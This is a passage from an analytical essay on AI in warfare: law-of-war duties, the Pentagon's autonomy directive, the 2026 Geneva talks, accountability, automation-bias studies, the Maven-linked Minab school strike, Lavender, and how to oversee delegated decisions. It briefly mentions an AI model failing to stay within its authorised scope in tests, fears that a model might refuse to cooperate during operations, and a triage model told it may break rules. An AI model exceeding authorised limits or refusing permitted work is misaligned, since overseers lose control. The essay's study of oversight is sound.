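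Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. For a ship's crew, whether a radar track is a bomber is a question of fact, and testers can count how often software gets it right. On land the facts can be harder to judge. Military Times recounts how in 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding, but software built to find people firing machine guns from cars would have flagged them.

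Distinction also requires interpretation. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about whether, for example, a civilian driving ammunition towards the front is doing so. A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Engineers have to turn such phrases into categories, and their choices settle some of these disputes for every later attack that uses the algorithm.

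The duty of precautions obliges attackers to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Deciding what is "feasible" can involve an unstated value judgment. Suppose a second drone could show whether a house is empty, but waiting for it gives the enemy a 1 per cent chance of killing four soldiers pinned down nearby, or 0.04 expected deaths. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the drone would reveal a family of five, waiting also prevents 0.25 expected civilian deaths, and most officers would wait. But if the soldiers' risk is 10 per cent, waiting means 0.4 expected deaths among them, and the officer has to decide how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, because the treaty sets no ratio between the two.

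The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. Estimating how many civilians a bomb will kill is a factual matter, and armed forces already use software for it. Estimating the military advantage is partly factual too. But deciding whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage is a value judgment, because the two have no common unit.

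### When reasonable commanders differ

Lawyers usually judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign adopted this standard in 2000. It expected commanders with different training and combat experience to disagree in some close cases, but to agree in many others that an attack was clearly disproportionate.

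The standard therefore rules out only what no reasonable commander would do and leaves the rest to whoever is in charge. The officers whom Statman and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether destroying an enemy headquarters could justify 100 civilian deaths. If all of them are reasonable, a commander may lawfully strike or hold fire. A judge could still find some of them unreasonable, since the survey shows only what officers think, but she would need a reason beyond the fact that others disagreed.

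On this reading, an algorithm could make decisions that meet the standard. Testers could give it past cases and check that it never allowed an attack that every officer on a panel would forbid. The algorithm would not need to find a right answer in disputed cases, because the law doesn't specify one.

This creates a problem that barely arises with human commanders, whose differences partly offset one another. Suppose a force finds 40 such headquarters, each with 100 civilians likely to die in a strike, and assigns them to officers at random. If a quarter of the officers would strike, the force makes about 10 attacks and kills about 1,000 civilians. If it instead uses software tuned to match one of those officers, it makes all 40 attacks and kills about 4,000. Each of the 40 attacks is as hard to challenge in court as each of the 10 was. A rule applied to one attack at a time can't account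 for the higher total, so whoever decides how readily the software strikes, within the lawful range, has more power over civilians than any single commander.

The standard also concerns how someone reached the decision. The treaty places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual these duties likewise fall on people, not weapons. If a commander lets software choose targets, the legal test is whether, when she switched it on, she could reasonably expect its attacks to be lawful. A captain who activates Phalanx on the open sea can easily meet that test. It is harder to meet for a commander who sends drones to hunt through a city for a week, because she would have to judge attacks that she can't yet describe.

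Military advantage can also change before anyone updates the software's limit on civilian deaths. Suppose the software may accept up to 30 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters because its staff is directing an offensive. By noon the staff has left and the building has almost no military value, but the limit is still 30. A person who noticed this would have to cancel the attack. Software can do the same only if someone has programmed it to detect the change and lower the limit.

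### The American directive

American forces must also follow the Pentagon's rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

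The directive is more precise about performance. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator.

The review comes in two stages. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve it. Before anyone fields it, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. A weapon has to go back through both stages if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change beyond what the original approval covered. If an army wanted to retune an autonomous weapon to each new commander, as In the Moment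 would retune a triage algorithm, its lawyers would have to decide how much retuning the original approval allowed.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles when attacks are too fast or too numerous
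- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second exception fits systems like Phalanx and Patriot. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objected that officials can waive the review and that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is in practice. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons the review covers, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

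The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the medic's tablet. The tablet could decide which of two soldiers dies without any of these officials knowing, even though they would all have to approve a drone that chose which of two empty trucks to destroy. Other rules still apply to the tablet, including the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for how they use it. But none of those principles specifies whose priorities a triage algorithm may follow.

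Software that plans and ranks is in a similar position. Suppose a program ranks 40 buildings for attack, a commander approves the first ten, and aircraft hit them with guided bombs. The bombs are exempt from the senior review because they strike only what she selected, and the program fires nothing. Just Security's article finds it unclear how the directive classifies software that proposes courses of action. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole kill chain, meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the ranking program under review, but not the tablet.

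### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for their use of AI, but the passage that does so concerns Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties and doesn't mention civilians in a war zone. The memorandum's opening section does list precise operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of AI. In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when the military uses tools that recommend targets.

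The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy does not change the law of war, but it will increase how much software that law has to govern. According to Military Times, the strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around what AI can do now. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an order from early in the year also required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That standard is often strict for distinction, but for proportionality it lets the force choose any point within the range that reasonable commanders would accept.

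Approval is getting faster too. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of getting the information they need, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Weighing both risks is sensible, but approving a request is easier than refusing it, because officials must sign an explanation for every refusal (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the forces' drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its organisers aim to have it working by October 2027.

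The "any lawful use" policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California judge struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority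 Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier and left open what the Pentagon's AI may lawfully decide.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. The parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

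The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The group must agree on the text by consensus, so it will need the support of the same states that refused to negotiate a treaty.

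Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and about 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Russia's objections finally blocked it after an all-night session, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments and national reviews like its own.

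China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018, but its papers define those weapons very narrowly. The ban would cover only weapons that are lethal, involve no human at any point, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. A weapon would have to meet all five conditions, so a navy could keep every system in use today by fitting an off switch.

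The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. The ICRC regretted the outcome in Geneva and pointed out that in a UN committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. A ban on unpredictable weapons could rule out a language model that advises firing or holding fire depending on how an officer words the report. But all these proposals concern weapons, so even the strictest would leave the medic's tablet and the program that ranks buildings to each country's own rules, unless negotiators wrote a much wider definition.

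### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so nobody can fairly be blamed if that behavior does harm.

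Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by asking who might answer for a wrongful killing. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and a truly autonomous weapon makes choices they did not build into it. The commander ordered its use, but the machine chose the victim. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

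Even if nobody could foresee a particular mistake, it doesn't follow that nobody could foresee a mistake. In the earlier invented example, air-defence software fires at 5 per cent of friendly aircraft. If a captain leaves it on while 20 of them fly past, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will fire at one or more. He can't know which aircraft it will be, but courts blame drivers who run a red light and hit someone, even though those drivers couldn't know whom they would hit.

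Engineers can also narrow the responsibility gap by freezing the software before a force uses it, so that testers examine the version that will make the decisions. Some harm will still occur that nobody foresaw. Armies already accept that nobody may be to blame for an accident caused by engine failure, but Sparrow could reply that an engine doesn't select its victims. That objection has some force for a weapon that chooses among many human targets, but very little for a gun that shoots at missiles.

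Contested decisions leave a different gap in accountability. Suppose the tablet allocates the blood to the second soldier, as its designers intended, and the first soldier dies. Nobody is to blame, because nobody made a mistake. But the dead man's father may still ask why his son went without, and he deserves an answer from a person who made that choice and will defend it.

DARPA's announcement assumes that the commander of the field hospital remains responsible for what the algorithm decides, since she answered the questions and it copies her priorities. Responsibility should start with her, because she chose to use the algorithm and could have refused. But criminal law is of limited help in holding her responsible. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing, but software can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have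 to show that the commander herself was at fault in using the algorithm, and the war crime of disproportionate attack requires that she knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Carelessness is mostly a matter for military discipline.

Suppose the algorithm makes 40 contested decisions in one night and matches what the commander would have done in 80 per cent of them. She would have decided about eight differently. If she had left a junior surgeon in charge, she would answer for appointing him and he would answer for those eight choices. With the algorithm, she still answers for appointing it, but nobody answers for the eight choices as the surgeon would have. She can fairly accept responsibility for all 40 if she knew the match rate and agreed to be bound by the results, much as someone does when granting a power of attorney. But she can tell the father only that she chose a system that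 usually decides as she would.

The reply is unfair if the commander never had a real choice. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". One example is the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 and faced a reprimand for failing to abort an interceptor he had not meant to launch. If headquarters orders a hospital to use the algorithm and engineers mistake the commander's medical error for one of her values, headquarters and the engineers bear most of the responsibility.

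The reply applies less well to DARPA's other use, in which a novice medic would carry a tablet running an algorithm modelled on a panel of experts. The medic would not have chosen the algorithm's priorities, and the experts would never have seen the casualties. Only the institution that selected the panel and issued the tablet can answer for the decision.

The second reply is that the state answers for the decision. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, usually without proof of what an individual soldier intended. If an army's software attacks civilians unlawfully, the state owes reparation just as it would if a soldier had done it, so the use of software leaves no gap in the state's legal responsibility.

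But the state is liable only for unlawful acts. If the strike falls within the range that reasonable commanders would accept, the state has broken no rule and owes the victims nothing, though it may choose to pay. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting liability. The father of the dead soldier would probably lose in court too, because American soldiers and their families generally can't sue the government over injuries connected with their service. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult if it built the tablet to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

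A state can also answer only for what it finds out. At the congressional hearing that Military Times covered, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's yearly report on civilian casualties should show whether AI played a part, which current law doesn't specifically require. An inspector general's review had found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data system, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the hearing that nobody may be able to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. If nobody can, neither the commander nor the state can give much of an explanation for the decision.

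The two replies work best together. The state should compensate the people harmed, since it has the money and can pay without first finding a culprit. The commander should answer for using the system where she did, and officials should answer for the priorities they put into it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing that a machine which accepts a certain level of civilian harm is working within limits that people set. He is right, and those people can be identified. The gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe then comes mostly from failing to record, before the system makes its first decision, who made each of these choices.

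### The objection from dignity

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if someone were always accountable for their use. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing is so grave that whoever does it must understand what a life is worth. Software can't understand this, so letting it kill someone treats that person as an object. This wrongs them even if a soldier could lawfully have killed them in the same situation.

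One reply to Heyns is that older weapons raise the same problem. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a sea mine explodes under any ship that comes close enough. Heyns's supporters can answer that a person chose where to aim the gun, but a person also set the limits within which the software operates. The cases differ in how much that person knew about who would die. The objection is therefore strong against a drone that hunts for people across a city and weak against one that attacks a tank its operator has just marked.

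Another reply is that the victims would rather live. If soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a battle and software would kill ten, the ten who survive gain far more than the other ten lose by being killed by a machine instead of a soldier. A defender of dignity can insist that such wrongs can't be added up. That would be hard to explain to the ten people who would die only if soldiers made the decisions, but nobody has yet shown that the software would save them.

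Triage is a good test of the objection that dignity requires a mind that understands the value of each life, because the tablet kills nobody but still decides who is likely to die. By that standard, tossing a coin for the blood would insult both soldiers, yet many people think a lottery between equal claims is respectful precisely because it considers nothing about them. It seems to matter more whether the soldier who loses could accept the reason. Whether the decision comes from a tablet or a surgeon, he could accept that his comrade had a better chance, even if he resented it, but not that his comrade was chosen for being from the right unit.

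The same test applies to the ICRC's concern about weapons that target people. A weapon that recognises people by type has to rely on a description, such as armed men of a certain age in a certain district. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who also testified, pointed out that if people build a system on the assumption that demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. The insult is then in the description, so soldiers who followed it would also insult their victims, but a soldier can look at a frightened man in a car and decide that the description is wrong.

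## Does human approval still amount to control when time is short?

Nick Ellison held fire in Kirkuk because he could see the face of a man in the car. An officer who approves targets on a screen has only what the software shows her and whatever she has time to look up. If it sends her 80 recommendations an hour, she has 45 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can check 15 and must accept the other 65 without checking them.

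Suppose an officer receives 80 recommendations an hour, has time to check 15 properly, and eight of the 80 are wrong. If she picks at random, her 15 would probably include one or two of the mistakes. If mistakes tend to look odd and she picks the odd ones, she might check four of them. A glance at the rest could reveal a target in the middle of a lake, but not that a building listed as a barracks is now a clinic. Checking all 80 properly would take more than five hours of work for every hour of recommendations, so the headquarters would need six officers instead of one.

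### How often people follow bad advice

An officer with too little time could also reject all the advice she can't check, so the danger depends on how people respond to advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with some of those features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

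People who knew least about AI changed their answers after getting advice from it about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so a low figure could reflect sound judgment or stubbornness. The survey also dates from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

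In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the others did so 18.2 per cent of the time.

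This is encouraging for armies, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean people often distrust AI too much. This figure is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The figure more likely includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

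People were far more trusting in a newer study from the Wharton business school, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

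Most participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People who consulted it when it was wrong gave its answer 73 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and about 31 per cent when it wasn't. Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though it was wrong about half the time.

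The 73 per cent figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because some people who followed the AI would have made the same mistake alone. People without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, probably often with the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 31 per cent is a better measure of the harm. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

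Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. Those odds compare following the AI with correcting it successfully. In the experiment with the limit, people followed wrong advice about as often under time pressure (72 per cent of the time) as without it (75 per cent). The limit mainly stopped people who rejected the wrong answer from finding the right one. The share who did both fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. The estimate of the tripled odds is also very imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from 3 per cent to nearly tenfold.

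An officer approving strikes has an easier task in one respect, because she only has to refuse bad recommendations, not come up with better ones. But she can't tell which are bad if she has no time to check them.

Shaw and Nave also found that people rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, instead of 20, when they earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. A targeting officer usually has a strong motive to be right, but may not learn of a mistake for weeks, if ever.

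The two sets of results differ so much partly because of when people saw the advice. In the aircraft task, they committed to an answer before seeing any. In the puzzles, they could consult the AI first, and those who did were probably unsure. An officer who approves recommendations also sees the software's answer first, so in that respect she is more like the people solving puzzles, although she may have a cadet's training. Neither experiment tested officers working through a queue of targets with 45 seconds for each.

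### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. It also uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

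Maven lets each person handle far more targets. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each of the 20 had more than 100 times as many to think about.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one about every 86 seconds. An article in War on the Rocks treats this as the time available for each targeting decision, which would be right if one team had made all the decisions in sequence that day. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each had nearly half an hour per target. Planners could also have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the average doesn't show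 how long anyone spent on a particular target.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more.

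The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the same compound. By 2016, a wall separated the school from the base. Satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and the school had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting, says that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

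Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed a series of smaller failures. The order for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets, and the units responsible for protecting civilians, which had lost staff, never reviewed the site. The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are correct, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says was not the software's function. Patriot crews also trusted their system too much in 2003, but that system was designed to classify what it tracked.

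The public evidence does not establish that Maven nominated the school as a target. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming it did, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), however, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, concludes only that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a site by passing on an old database entry.

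The investigation's findings might settle this, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months by September. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

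Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab. They may be right, but the human decision didn't prevent the mistake. More time alone might not have helped. An officer who spent four minutes rereading the targeting database would have found the same wrong entry and approved the strike with more confidence. She would have needed a source that didn't depend on the database, such as a recent image of the playground, and enough time to look at it.

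### Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The article reported that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

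The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept in an identification.

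If the officer's account is accurate, an analyst working at his speed would approve up to 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. Checking that each target was a man would catch few of those mistakes, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would still pass.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders' standard mattered more than the speed. Suppose the program's confidence scores are accurate and every name on a list scores exactly the minimum. Lowering that minimum from 90 to 80 per cent then doubles the share of mistakes, from one in ten to one in five. Even if analysts spent an hour confirming each score, they would not reduce that share, because they would need other evidence to find the mistakes.

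### When a quick approval is sound

Anna Mysyshyn told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing added that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised judgment before a strike. A log of approvals wouldn't help much, because it would record careful and careless approvals in the same way.

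The opposing view is that a quick approval can be sound if people did the checking earlier. A captain who turns on Phalanx approves every shot in advance and isn't expected to study each missile. Similarly, a staff might spend weeks on a target, with analysts and lawyers, so that the officer on duty needs only 20 seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. Steven Feldstein's point about limits that people set beforehand gives this view some support. He also told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

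This argument holds only if the earlier check is still valid when the missile is launched. Suppose 1 per cent of military sites pass into civilian use each year. If analysts checked 1,000 targets one month before the first strike, about one of them would have changed by then. If they last checked ten years before, about 96 would have changed. The officer's 20-second review would be enough in the first case and reckless in the second, yet her screen could look the same in both. An earlier check also can't cover a truck that the software first noticed ten minutes ago, unless someone has tested how well the software recognises such trucks.

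Disagreements about values are harder to settle in advance. The article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is quietly discussing a ceasefire through an intermediary. He is about to move, and nobody knows where he will go next. Analysts may have verified the building, his identity and the expected harm to civilians weeks ago, but that work doesn't settle whether his death is worth the collapse of the talks. The officer is unlikely to work that out in 45 seconds, and good officers might still disagree after a day.

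A medic could approve the tablet's choice in a second if he had studied and accepted its priorities before deployment. He would then be confirming a judgment he had already made. But he would still be relying on the tablet's estimate of each soldier's chances of survival, which depends on wounds that nobody had seen before that day.

### Delegation that nobody authorised

When an officer approves a recommendation she has no time to check, the software is in effect making the decision. The table shows how this becomes more common as the pace of work increases. It assumes that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, that the officer checks 15 an hour at random, and that a check catches nine mistakes in ten.

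| Recommendations per hour | Checked | Accepted on trust | Share of all recommendations that are wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 5.5% |
| 80 | 15 | 65 | 8.3% |
| 300 | 15 | 285 | 9.6% |

At 80 cases an hour, the software decides 81 per cent of them. These are whichever cases the officer doesn't get to, so their number grows on a busy night and shrinks on a quiet one. Proper delegation requires someone to define these cases in advance, and nobody did. Officially, the officer makes all 80 decisions, so the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons doesn't apply. The officials who would have to approve a weapon that chose 65 targets an hour may never hear of this arrangement.

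Tests can also miss this problem. If testers watch an officer and the software handle 15 recommendations an hour, they will find that 1 per cent of the recommendations are wrong but approved. At 80 an hour, with the same officer and software, the share is more than eight times as high. The test result could also make the officer less careful. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests matched the conditions of use, but tests at 15 recommendations an hour would not match use at 80.

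Accepting recommendations on trust can be reasonable. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, spending four minutes checking each would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented whenever people were in danger during the wait. But to know the error rate, a force would have to test the software as a decision-maker, measuring how often it is wrong when nobody corrects it. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without a measured error rate, neither the officer nor her superiors can tell whether the 65 unchecked approvals are safer than the 15 she checked.

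The medic's tablet could gain authority in the same way. Suppose an army approves it only to give advice, after trials in which each medic had ten minutes per casualty. Then an ambush leaves one medic with 12 wounded soldiers, and he accepts all 12 recommendations without checking them because he needs both hands to stop the bleeding. The tablet now decides who gets the blood, although the army never chose which surgeon's priorities it should follow.

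## What would adequate oversight of a delegated decision require?

If an army wants software on a medic's tablet to decide who gets blood, it should say so in a document signed by an officer before an ambush happens. Singh (2025) sorts human oversight by when a person can act: before an AI's action is final, while the AI operates, or afterwards. If a decision is too fast for anyone to step in, people have to control the software beforehand by limiting what it may decide, and afterwards by revoking its authority if it decides badly.

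### Before use

The officer who signs the delegation should already have the authority to make the decision herself, like the commander of a field hospital. Her document states the conditions for using the tablet in terms a medic can check on the spot, such as "at this station, with more than five casualties per medic and evacuation expected within two hours" rather than "mass-casualty events," which is too vague. The evacuation limit is included because the tablet's survival estimates assume quick surgery.

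An army shouldn't rely on the software to stay within its authorised limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A separate, much simpler device should enforce the limits, such as a lock on the blood pump that blocks commands from the tablet once the authorised period ends.

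The commander also lists forbidden options, and engineers have to keep that list separate from the profile of the person the tablet copies. For one attribute, a low focus on protocol, Hu and colleagues instructed their triage model that it could "make exceptions or break rules" if it believed a rule didn't fit the situation or led to a worse outcome. That can be a good trait in a surgeon, but a tablet with the same trait might make an exception to the rule against favouring its own side. The program should therefore delete the forbidden options first and compare only the rest with the profile.

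The document has to name the person or panel whose judgment the tablet copies. Researchers have not settled how to choose them. DARPA (2025) wrote in a notice to small companies, "We need to understand what to align to." An army that fields a tablet before researchers settle this is still choosing whose judgment to copy, so someone should sign for that choice.

The medic should be able to tell when the algorithm is about to take over and be able to prevent it. A rule that it takes over after 60 seconds without a choice works if the tablet counts down aloud. Testers should also try every combination of settings, because the Patriot launch at the F/A-18 happened when an order to make launchers ready reached batteries that were still in automatic mode.

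The same kind of condition would expose the hidden delegation when approvers run out of time. For the officer who gets 80 recommendations an hour, a rule could count any case she hasn't checked within 45 seconds as the software's decision. The log would then record 65 machine decisions an hour, and her superiors would have to authorise them, send more officers or slow down.

Finally, the delegation needs an expiry date, perhaps after three months, and should lapse sooner if the commander leaves or engineers change the software. If nobody renews it, the tablet goes back to giving only advice. Without an expiry date, the tablet would keep its authority until someone found a reason to object, and staff at a busy headquarters might not look for one.

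### What testing can show

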